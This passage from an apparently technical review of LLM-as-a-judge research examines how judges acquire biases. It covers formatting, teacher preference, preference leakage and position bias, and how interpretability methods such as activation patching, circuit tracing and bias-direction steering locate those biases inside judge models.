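A more direct test is to delete the suspected examples and retrain from scratch. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. For each feature, they tested the models on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for that formatting. The model trained on all the data preferred bold text in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they deleted every training pair in which an answer contained either feature, the figures fell to 49% and 52.5%, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

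The deletion removed 57% of the training data and made the reward model less accurate. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, for instance, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Part of the change in formatting preferences could therefore be due to having less data, and deleting the same amount of data at random would have shown how much.

But Zhang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, and its results make this explanation unlikely. They removed the formatting from the data, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one only in having a list. Adding 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%, and the same share of bold examples raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. So few examples are enough because formatting is the only difference between the answers that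 can explain the label. In natural preference data, the answers also differ in content, so the same number of pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

Deleting the biased examples does not always work so well. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used a similar set-up and found that deletion only partly reduced the formatting bias and also lowered accuracy on RewardBench. In the baseline for Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, the preference for bold text was still 57.5%. That is only about two standard errors above 50%, so it may be chance, but the base model could also have contributed.

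A judge's biases also depend on who labels its training data. In the data Zhang and colleagues examined, both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. A judge trained on GPT-4's labels may therefore learn preferences it would not have learned from human labels.

### Learning from a teacher's verdicts

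Developers often train small judges with GPT-4 as the teacher. GPT-4 compares pairs of answers and supplies a label and written feedback for each pair, and the small judge learns to imitate both. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that such judges overrate the teacher's answers, which they call teacher preference bias. In their account, GPT-4 favours its own answers when it creates the training data, and the small judge learns to do the same.

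Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Mistral 7B as judges, one on GPT-4's labels and comments and the other on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels and comments for the same pairs of answers. They then gave both judges pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer with deliberate flaws, such as going off topic or including false facts. A judge that favours GPT-4's answers should do badly on this test.

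To separate the effects of the feedback and the labels, they repeated the training using only examples on which both teachers had chosen the same answer, so that only the feedback differed. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each judge picked the better answer, for two sets of training pairs.

| Training pairs | Examples used | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
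| AutoJ | All | 26.9 | 18.2 |
| AutoJ | Same label only | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4 | 25.3 |
| Preference Collection | Same label only | 32.0 | 24.7 |

The judge taught by GPT-4 did worse in every case, even though it was more accurate on two ordinary benchmarks when trained on all the examples. The gap remained when the labels were identical, so the feedback evidently contributes to the bias. Removing the examples whose labels disagreed reduced the gap from 8.7 to 5.0 points for AutoJ, but increased it from 6.1 to 7.3 for Preference Collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that both labels and feedback contribute, but these changes are small and inconsistent, so they are only weak evidence that labels do.

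Another of their experiments also points to the feedback. Filtering out suspicious labels raised the accuracy of the judge taught by GPT-4 from 18.2% to 27.4%. Having GPT-3.5 revise the feedback raised it to 33.5%, and doing both raised it to 39.1%. But they told GPT-3.5 to look for severe flaws, which would help on this test whether or not GPT-4's feedback was biased towards its own answers.

Because the teacher was changed directly, these results show that it influences the judge's errors. They are less conclusive about what the judge learned. GPT-4's feedback often praised depth and extensive citations, which are typical of its own answers. A judge that learned to value these qualities would overrate polished but off-topic answers from any model. Showing that the judge specifically prefers the teacher's answers would also require testing it on deceptive answers written by other models.

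### When the judge's own student is graded

Bias can also arise when the model being graded learned from the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Preference Leakage*. Developers often train a smaller model on answers written by a strong model, then use the same strong model to grade the smaller one's answers. The smaller model may have picked up the strong model's style, which the strong model then rewards.

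Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a student model on each set of answers, first using copies of Mistral 7B and then copies of Qwen 2.5 14B. Each of the three original models then judged the students against each other. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is (60 − 50)/50 = 20% above the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage and the same percentage for Gemini and its student.

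The GPT-4o–Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The Llama–Gemini pair scored 16.4% and 21.9%, while the GPT-4o–Llama pair scored close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). A score near zero does not mean that both judges are fair, because the score measures only how much two judges disagree about each other's students. It would also be zero if GPT-4o and Llama favoured the same student equally.

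The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that supplied the training data. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related versions of those two models judged instead, and to 2.8% with older versions. The score rose as the training data contained more of the strong models' answers, with no clear threshold for the effect to appear. It was 5.2% when the strong models only chose between existing answers instead of writing them, and −2.7% when the students only saw a few of the strong models' answers as examples in the prompt. Because Li and colleagues changed the training data and method directly, this is fairly strong evidence that the bias enters through training on the judge's answers.

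They also tested whether the judges could recognise their own students' writing. The judges' accuracy was mostly around or below chance, but a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contained traces of the teachers that the judges could not identify when asked, which counts against the idea that a judge must consciously recognise related text to favour it.

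Some of these traces are stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and removing distinctive wording lowered it to 11.2%. But rewriting answers with the same model always makes them more alike, so these numbers do not cleanly separate the effects of style, formatting and wording.

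A model can pass on its values as well as its style to models trained on its answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained teacher models on the opinions of different groups, then trained student models on the teachers' answers to unrelated tasks, including school mathematics. On average, the students moved towards the values of their teacher's group. The study did not test judges, but it suggests that related models can come to share preferences that their common training data never mentions.

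Something similar may happen when a model learns to rank documents from a judge's labels. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to label the training data and an independent one to evaluate the result. A smaller model trained on the ranker's output scored 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality, while the ranker itself scored 0.577. The hypothesis is that the ranker had learned quirks of the judge that labelled its data, and that the smaller model lacked the capacity to copy them. Li and colleagues, however, found the most leakage in the smallest student models.

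### Biases with no known origin

Formatting biases have the clearest origin, because researchers have removed them by deleting training data and produced them by adding it. Experiments also show that changing the base model, the teacher or the student's training data affects a judge's later verdicts. But for length, jargon and vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues showed only that further training can reduce a judge's preference.

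None of these experiments shows which stage of training causes position bias. One possible cause is that the better answer appears more often in one position in the training data. Researchers could test this by training several copies of a judge on the same pairs, putting the better answer first in, for example, 50%, 60% or 70% of them. If this is the cause, the bias should grow with that share and be small at 50%. If the bias remains large at 50%, the base model is a more likely source, and researchers should repeat the same training with other base models.

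The effects of apologies and expert labels are also unexplained. To test whether safe refusals teach judges to favour apologies, researchers could remove the apologies from the training data, keep the refusals and retrain the judge. Liu and colleagues explain how a small judge could inherit a preference for GPT-4's answers, but not why GPT-4 had that preference.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Besides retraining such models, researchers can compare the circuits of a fine-tuned judge and its base model. A circuit is the small set of components that produces a particular behaviour.

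## How a judge computes its verdict internally

Researchers can also look for the causes of a judge's errors in the computation that turns a prompt into a rating. Two studies from 2026 trace this computation in open models. Both focus mainly on how judges respond to real differences in quality rather than to irrelevant cues, but they narrow down where in the model a bias could enter.

### Patching, reading and removing parts of a model

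Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a correct summary (the clean version) and the same summary with a wrong name in it (the corrupt version). Researchers run the judge on the clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the corrupt prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the MLP output at layer 20 for the last token, with the saved one. If the rating recovers, that activation carries information about the error. The size of the recovery is

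effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Suppose the expected rating is 4.2 for the clean summary, 2.7 for the corrupt one and 3.9 after patching. The effect is (3.9 − 2.7) / (4.2 − 2.7) = 0.8, so patching the activation recovers 80% of the lost rating. A negative effect means that patching lowered the rating further. The effects of different activations need not add up to 1, because the same information passes through many layers and researchers can restore it at any of them. The formula is unreliable when the clean and corrupt ratings are almost equal. With ratings of 4.20 and 4.18, a stray change of 0.01 would give an effect of 0.5.

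The logit lens shows at which layer a rating becomes readable. It converts the activations of earlier layers into token probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies only to the last layer. If the token "2" becomes likely at layer 26, the model has formed its rating by then. It may have formed the rating earlier, in a form that this conversion cannot decode.

Ablation removes a component to see what changes. Researchers either set its output to zero or replace it with an average or a value from another prompt, and the choice can change the result. Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) selected 12 neurons (single units inside the MLPs) in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing them with their values from other questions had almost no effect,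 because these neurons have nearly the same value whatever the question. The model's answers depended on that constant value, but the neurons held no detectable information about the particular capital.

### From a planted error to a rating

Vasava and Jiang applied all three methods to Themis and Prometheus, which rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4o inserted one error in each summary. Four types of error affected readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling and a scrambled order. The other four affected accuracy: a wrong name, a wrong number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, and a negation or antonym that reverses the meaning.

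Patching first had an effect at the wrong word itself, in the MLPs of layers 0 to 5 (the layers run from 0 to 31). The role of attention then depended on the type of error. For a wrong preposition, patching also had an effect at the next two or three tokens, where the judge would find the grammatical context. For a wrong name or number, the effect stayed at the error and appeared in the middle layers. Vasava and Jiang suggest that the judge compares the word with the article in these layers. This is plausible, but patching shows only where information matters, not what the model does with it.

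The information then reaches the last token, where the judge produces its rating. In Themis, the attention outputs that matter at this token are in layers 13 to 15. The MLPs matter mostly from layer 15 upwards, where patching a single one recovered 15% of the difference between the two runs on average, compared with 1% below layer 15. According to the logit lens, the rating tokens have almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability then rises steeply around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, whatever the type of error. The rating itself does depend on the type of error. Themis gave a 2 for wrong names and reversed meanings but a 4 for wrong tenses.

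Vasava and Jiang describe this as a two-stage process in which attention finds the error and carries the information to the last token, and later MLPs write the rating. This description fits Themis better than Prometheus. In Prometheus, attention at the last token also matters in layers 19 to 21 and 29 to 30, and patching the final MLP moves the output away from the clean rating.

They also set each of the 1,024 attention heads to zero in turn. In Themis, 30% of the heads with a clear effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times what an even spread across layers would give. In Prometheus, 40% were in layers 10 to 15, only about twice the even share. Some of these heads pushed the rating down in response to the error, and others kept it higher. Zeroing a head also removes its usual output, so some of these heads, like Yavuz's neurons, may matter because the model needs that output and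 not because they respond to the error.

The ratings appeared at the same layers when Vasava and Jiang switched to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, so the result doesn't depend on one set of news summaries. But they tested only two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and only on summaries.

To see what judge training had added, they repeated the analysis on Llama 3 8B, the base model of Themis. Llama also carried the information to the last token around layer 13, and its later MLPs had a similar average effect (0.131, against 0.151 in Themis). However, its MLPs below layer 15 had a larger average effect at the last token (0.056, against 0.010 in Themis), and the rating appeared at layer 28 instead of 26. Judge training therefore seems to have adjusted a process that the base model already had. This makes it more plausible that a judge can inherit biases from its base model, as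 the experiments on agency and communion words suggested, but the comparison did not test for any bias.

Vasava and Jiang's study cannot explain why judges miss errors, because it kept only pairs in which the error shifted the expected rating by at least 0.05. The study needed a shift because the patching formula divides by it. Only about 25 to 40% of the readability pairs and 50 to 70% of the accuracy pairs qualified. In the rest, the early layers may not have encoded the error, or the information may have reached the last token without affecting the rating. Researchers could check by training a small classifier on the last token's activations. If it can tell flawed summaries from correct ones that the judge rates the same, the information reached the last token but the later layers didn't use it.

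The model may also process a flattering label through a different internal pathway from a wrong name. Work on bias directions, such as Xu and colleagues' research, starts from cues of this kind.

### A shared evaluator and separate formatters

The other study, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), examines why a model's verdicts depend on the required answer format. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the two answers don't flatly contradict each other, but the second is more negative about the same content.

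Feldhus and colleagues traced the circuits behind such verdicts in five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, explains that circuits show how components work together across layers, whereas descriptions of single activations treat each one in isolation. The five models rated the grammar of sentences, the logical consistency of two statements, the similarity of two sentences, the positivity of Yelp reviews, and the helpfulness of answers from RewardBench. Only the helpfulness task resembles what judge models usually do.

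Patching every connection between components would take too long, since Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task alone. Feldhus and colleagues therefore estimated each effect:

estimated effect = (sender's clean output − sender's corrupt output) · gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the receiving component's input would change the expected rating. One backward pass computes the gradients for all connections.

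To check the estimates, they started from the corrupt prompt, restored the highest-ranked connections and measured the recovery with the patching formula. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating for the median pair. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing. The four exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on reviews and RewardBench answers, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama 3.1 8B on logical consistency and reviews.

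They then traced every task again, this time prompting the model for a label, such as "Yes" or "No", instead of a rating. They call the part that the rating and label circuits share the latent evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit task formatters. For example, of the 17 attention heads in Gemma 3 12B's grammar circuits, 3 belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit.

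The shared part could contain anything that both prompts require, including the ability to read, so Feldhus and colleagues tested whether it is specific to judging. Judging collapsed when they disabled enough of the evaluator's connections. They also tested the models on knowledge questions, once with the evaluator's components set to zero and once with an equal number of random heads and MLPs set to zero. In four of the five models, removing the evaluator hurt performance less than removing random components on every test but one. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator and to 20% without the random components. In the exception, Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the evaluator and to 56% without the random components.

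This is weaker evidence for a separate judging system than it may seem. A fall from 78% to 48% is still severe, and when Qwen2.5 7B completed factual sentences, removing the evaluator cut its accuracy from 45% to 5%, about as much as the control did. The control's random components could also come from early layers, which all later layers depend on, while the evaluator lies mostly in the middle and late layers. A fairer control would remove random components at the same depth as the evaluator. It would also measure judging under the same intervention, because the collapse in judging came from replacing connections with their values from the opposite text, not from setting whole components to zero.

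### Whether the formatter is at fault

Feldhus and colleagues tested the split between evaluator and formatter more directly by transferring activations between formats. They saved the evaluator's activations while a model was rating a good text highly, then inserted them into the model as it processed a label prompt about a bad text. If the evaluator represents quality the same way in both formats, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes". The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

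| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Logic | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the transfer changed at least 99% of verdicts on the logic, similarity and RewardBench tasks, and all 26 on the grammar task. Across the other four models, it changed fewer than 10% of verdicts in 11 of 19 combinations.

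Feldhus and colleagues think the evaluator computes a stable judgment and the failures occur because some formatters cannot turn it into a label. They concede that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator's activations are specific to the format. If so, the model has no single judgment underlying its inconsistent answers.

Three results count against one of their arguments, which is that an inserted judgment might get divided among the logic task's three labels without making any of them the most likely. The logit lens does show Gemma 3 27B's formatter spreading probability fairly evenly over those labels, while on the similarity task it strongly favours one label. But Qwen2.5 7B changed 99.1% of its verdicts on the same logic task, and Gemma 3 27B changed none on grammar, which has only two labels. The transfer also left Gemma 3 27B's average probability for the positive label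 on the logic task unchanged at 8.0%.

Their other main argument comes from steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. A vector computed from grammar ratings raised Gemma 3 27B's average rating on the logic task from 3.36 to 4.94, and the effect was similar in the other models. This suggests that different tasks share a direction for quality. But the grammar and logic prompts both asked for ratings, so the result provides little evidence on whether different formats share one.

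Another steering test did cross formats, and it favours the rival explanation. Feldhus and colleagues computed a vector from yes-or-no prompts on the similarity task and added it to rating prompts on the same task. Gemma 3 27B's average rating barely changed, from 3.71 to 3.70. Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 2.86 to 2.08, and only Llama's rose noticeably, from 3.04 to 3.47. They interpret this as another failure of the formatter, but on the same similarity prompts, the vector from grammar ratings raised Gemma's average to 4.66 and Qwen's to 4.95. The rating formatter can evidently turn a suitable vector into a high rating, so the more natural explanation is that the vector from yes-or-no prompts did not represent quality in the form that rating prompts use.

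Transferring whole patterns from label prompts to rating prompts gave a similar result. In 22 of 24 combinations, fewer than 7% of ratings rose to 4 or 5. Feldhus and colleagues had predicted this because five rating tokens compete for the probability. But competition does not explain why transferring a positive judgment lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average grammar rating from 2.29 to 1.65. The larger models may also have backup routes that the transfer did not overwrite, in which case a failure to raise ratings would be little evidence for or against either explanation.

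The study therefore gives good evidence for a shared evaluator in Qwen2.5 7B, at least when activations are transferred from ratings to labels, but it has not shown that formatters cause the inconsistency in the other models. Even for Qwen2.5 7B, the study only transferred activations from good texts to bad ones, so part of the effect could be a general push towards "Yes". Inserting the activations of a one-star rating into a prompt about a good text would test this.

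A bias should appear in every output format if it arises in a shared evaluator, but in only one if it arises in a formatter. Running the same perturbation test with ratings and with labels would give a first indication of where the bias arises. Methods that score answers from a judge's inner layers could bypass a faulty formatter, but not a biased evaluator.

### An architectural account of position bias

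*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to the only two parts of a transformer that depend on the order of the answers. The other parts, including the MLPs, process each token's vector separately, so they apply the same computation wherever an answer appears.

One of the two parts is causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A judge therefore processes the first answer without any information about the second, but can compare the second answer with the first while processing the second. The other part is position encoding, which gives the attention heads information about how far apart two tokens are. In the most common type, rotary position embedding, attention tends to weaken with distance, which favours the answer nearer the end of the prompt.

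Causal attention tends to favour the beginning of the input. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this tendency builds up over the layers. A simplified case shows why. It has three tokens, each attending equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and leaves out the rest of the model. After one layer, the third token's vector contains one third of each original token, the second token's vector is half made of the first token, and the first token's vector consists only of itself. When the third token averages these vectors in the next layer, the shares become 61% for the first token, 28% for the second and 11% for the third. Position encoding favours later tokens, so the overall preference depends on the balance between the two effects.

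Wang and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention between the two answers while keeping the position encoding. If causal attention favours the first answer, blocking it should move the preference towards the second, as it did in Llama 3 8B. Without the block, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 80.3% when the better answer came first and 66.0% when it came second. With the block, these figures were 43.7% and 66.7%. But in Qwen 1.5 7B, the block increased the first position's advantage from 8 to 17 points, so the simple account of two opposing pulls does not hold for every judge.

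Their proposed fix, PINE, changes the attention computation in every layer:

1. Each answer can attend to the other, while the tokens within an answer still attend only to earlier ones.
2. The software measures how strongly the tokens attend to each answer when position is ignored.
3. It then assigns new positions, with the answer that gets more attention placed closer. When the model processes an answer's own tokens, that answer always counts as the last.

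None of these steps uses the original order, so the verdict cannot depend on it. Wang and colleagues prove this formally. The method needs no training. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning questions, in per cent. The average of the two fixed orders is calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
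| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves accuracy by 8 to 10 points over a random order in most cases. But a random order should give roughly the average accuracy of the two fixed orders, and for both Llama models its accuracy is lower than either. Compared with that average, PINE gains almost nothing for Llama 3 8B, 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B and 6.4 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and loses about 7 points for Qwen 1.5 72B, which is not in the table. PINE roughly doubles the running time, as does the usual remedy of judging every pair in both orders. In the paper's comparison with a remedy of that kind, PINE was 4 to 5 points more accurate on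 reasoning questions for two small judges, but less than 1 point more accurate on RewardBench as a whole.

The newest judge in these tests, Qwen 2.5 72B, dates from 2024, so the tests do not show how PINE would affect current judges. The best general-purpose judges show hardly any position bias, so PINE would improve them little. Testing it on typed decision models, in which the bias has returned, would be more useful, provided their weights are public.

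The architecture also can't be the whole cause. Qwen 1.5 4B strongly favours the second answer and Qwen 1.5 110B the first, although both have causal attention and position encoding. These features allow order to affect the verdict, but training must largely determine how much and in which direction.

### Several circuits can fit the same verdicts

A circuit that reproduces a judge's ratings may be only one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity. They tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many parts of this network computed XOR perfectly on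 their own, and each could be explained by several arrangements of logic gates.

Yavuz found something similar in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions in two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to his enemy, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The full group made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same.

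The judge circuits show signs of the same problem. Feldhus and colleagues split their data in half and traced a circuit on each half. On grammar, the two circuits shared 76% of the connections found in either half for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 34% for Gemma 3 27B. The overlap in components was much higher than the overlap in connections, so they suggest that larger models have several equivalent routes. They also compared their method with ACDC, an older method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. On ten pairs from the logic task, the two methods shared only 2 to 3% of the connections they found, though this was still more than chance. The few components found by all the methods were in the middle and late layers.

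The 200 connections that recover a judge's rating are therefore sufficient, but a different set of connections might also be sufficient. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers could accept this and require only that an explanation make correct predictions or allow them to control the model. To test a biased judge this way, researchers would disable the suspected circuit and repeat the perturbation test on new prompts, because a second circuit could produce the same bias.

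Such alternatives may be most common when the model is least certain. In Yavuz's experiments, separate subsets each changed the answer in 13 of 15 cases in which the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of 13 in which it clearly preferred it. Yavuz chose the line between slight and clear preference after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds for judges, the uncertain verdicts that cues change most easily would also be the hardest to trace to a single circuit.

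## Finding and steering bias directions in a judge's activations

Researchers can measure how a cue, such as a flattering label, moves the judge's activations instead of tracing the components that produce a verdict. If the label moves the activations in much the same direction for many different answers, then adding that direction to the activations should raise the score when the label is absent, and subtracting it should lower the score when the label is present.

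### From matched prompts to a direction

Suppose an activation contained only two numbers instead of several thousand. An answer without a label produces (1, 2), and the same answer with the label produces (1, 5), so the label moves the activation by (0, 3). Researchers usually divide this difference by its length, here 3, to get the bias direction v = (0, 1).

To steer the judge, researchers add a multiple of v at one layer, and the later layers continue from the result:

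h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the original activation and α is the strength. Setting α = 3 moves the unlabelled answer from (1, 2) to (1, 5), where the label would have put it. Setting α = −3 moves a different, labelled answer from (3, 4) to (3, 1).

In a real judge, the difference also depends on the particular answer, so researchers combine many pairs. They can average the differences, take their geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers, or compute the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They can also train a linear classifier to distinguish activations recorded with the cue from those recorded without it, and use the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the bias direction.

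A related intervention, projection, removes everything along v instead of a fixed amount:

h′ = h − (h·v)·v

This turns (3, 4) into (3, 0) and needs no α. But it also turns (1, 2) into (1, 0), even though that answer never had a label.

### Penalties and rewards for seven cues

Xu and colleagues did the most detailed study of bias directions in judges. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, had six models answer them, and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven cues. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10. The prompt reserved scores of 7 or higher for exceptional answers, which left room for scores to rise.

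Every judge lowered its scores for unfavourable cues, by 0.36 points on average for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues raised scores by an average of only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and these averages leave out two cues whose favourable versions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores. The table shows how each cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's average score of 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
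|---|---|---|
| Reviews by others | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations, or notes that they are missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Longer or shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Note on revision | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Name of a strong or weak model | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Scholarly or emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that judges penalize bad signs more readily than they reward good ones. But a note saying that most reviewers liked the answer lowered its score by almost half a point. Any review note may therefore lower the score by a fixed amount, with good and bad reviews then raising or lowering it equally. The two figures in the first row would fit a fixed penalty of 1.01 points and an effect of 0.55 points for what the note says. Testing a neutral note, like the one about a software engineer that Lukassen and colleagues used, would show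 whether this is right.

Some of the opposites are also unequal in strength. The favourable identity was an LGBTQ+ advocate and the unfavourable one a known extremist.

Three graduate students compared answers with and without four of these cues and rated them equal in quality. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges' penalties are a bias rather than a sensible use of information. But the students compared the two versions directly, so they could see that the answer itself had hardly changed. The judge saw one version at a time, so it had more reason to rely on the cue.

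### How the cues move the activations

Xu and colleagues recorded the activation of the last token at every layer in three judges. The activations for answers without cues formed a tight cluster, and those for most answers with cues lay well outside it. The cues changed the direction of the activations but had little effect on their length except at the last layer.

Each cue's effect was spread over a few dimensions. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for 39 to 47% of the variation in how a cue moved the activations, so any single bias direction leaves out more than half of it. Three directions accounted for 71 to 79% and five for 83 to 89%. These figures are the basis for the claim that each bias occupies 3 to 5 of the 4,096 dimensions.

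The direction researchers find therefore depends on the method they use. The directions from the three methods that summarise differences had cosines of at least 0.93 with each other, and those from three methods that separate the two groups had cosines of at least 0.91. Between the two kinds of method, the cosines were only 0.55 to 0.65. This similarity is not chance, because two random directions would have a cosine near 0, but a cosine of 0.6 is still an angle of 53 degrees.

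The directions also differ between judges. After Xu and colleagues aligned the three models' activation spaces, the directions for the same cue had cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 between models, so a direction found in one judge would probably work less well in another.

### Steering scores down and back up

Xu and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B. To imitate a bias, they added a cue's direction to the model's activations on prompts without the cue. They chose the steering strength that changed the scores most while keeping at least 93% of outputs valid and preserving the ranking of the answers at least as well as including the cue in the text did.

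They measured the result by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far scores must move, on average, to turn one set into another. If every score falls by one point, the distance is 1. The table compares the cue itself with steering along its own direction, along other cues' directions, and along random directions of the same strength.

| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
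|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by others | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Note that nobody reviewed the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's own direction moved scores 6 to 11 times as far as random directions did, so the effect does not come just from disturbing the model. Other cues' directions had 39 to 45% as much effect as the cue's own, so Xu and colleagues infer that the directions have a common part and a part specific to each cue.

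But steering exaggerated the bias, moving scores about twice as far as the cue itself did. At this strength, even the wrong cue's direction moved scores 72 to 91% as far as the real cue had. The evidence for separate directions would be clearer if steering had moved scores only as far as the cue did.

To undo a bias, Xu and colleagues subtracted its direction from the judge's activations on answers whose scores a cue had lowered by at least two points. This removed 62% of the shift for missing citations, 61% for bad reviews and 52% for the note that nobody had reviewed the answer. When they estimated the direction on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, the figures fell to 54%, 51% and 45%. About half of the bias remained, although Xu and colleagues describe this as restoring baseline scoring.

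Having a language model rewrite the answer to remove the cue eliminated only 9 to 15% of the shift. This is surprisingly little, because deleting a review note by hand would restore the original prompt and therefore the original score, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer steering in practice. Steering also required knowing which cue was present, and the test covered only answers that the cue had affected. Subtracting the same direction when the judge scores an unaffected answer would presumably make the score too high.

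### What else the direction may contain

Xu and colleagues estimated their directions only from pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points, because a cue that doesn't change the score causes no error to explain. But the two prompts in each selected pair differ in score as well as in the cue. If the judge is about to print 6 for one prompt and 4 for the other, the activations near the end of the model must already reflect that difference. Steering with a direction computed from those activations would lower scores even if the direction contained nothing about reviews or citations.

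This problem is greatest for the strongest results, which mostly come from layer 31, the last layer. It is less of a concern for a direction from layer 15, because Vasava and Jiang could not read a rating that early in a closely related model. For bad reviews, steering at layer 15 still moved scores by 1.74 points, about as far as the cue did. So the layer 15 direction probably represents more than a change in the number about to be printed, but it could still represent a low assessment of the answer, whatever the cause.

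As a further control, researchers could collect pairs in which a real mistake lowers the score by two points, compute a direction in the same way, and steer with it. If this direction moved scores as far as the one for bad reviews, and the two directions had a high cosine similarity, the supposed bias direction would mostly be a direction for bad answers.

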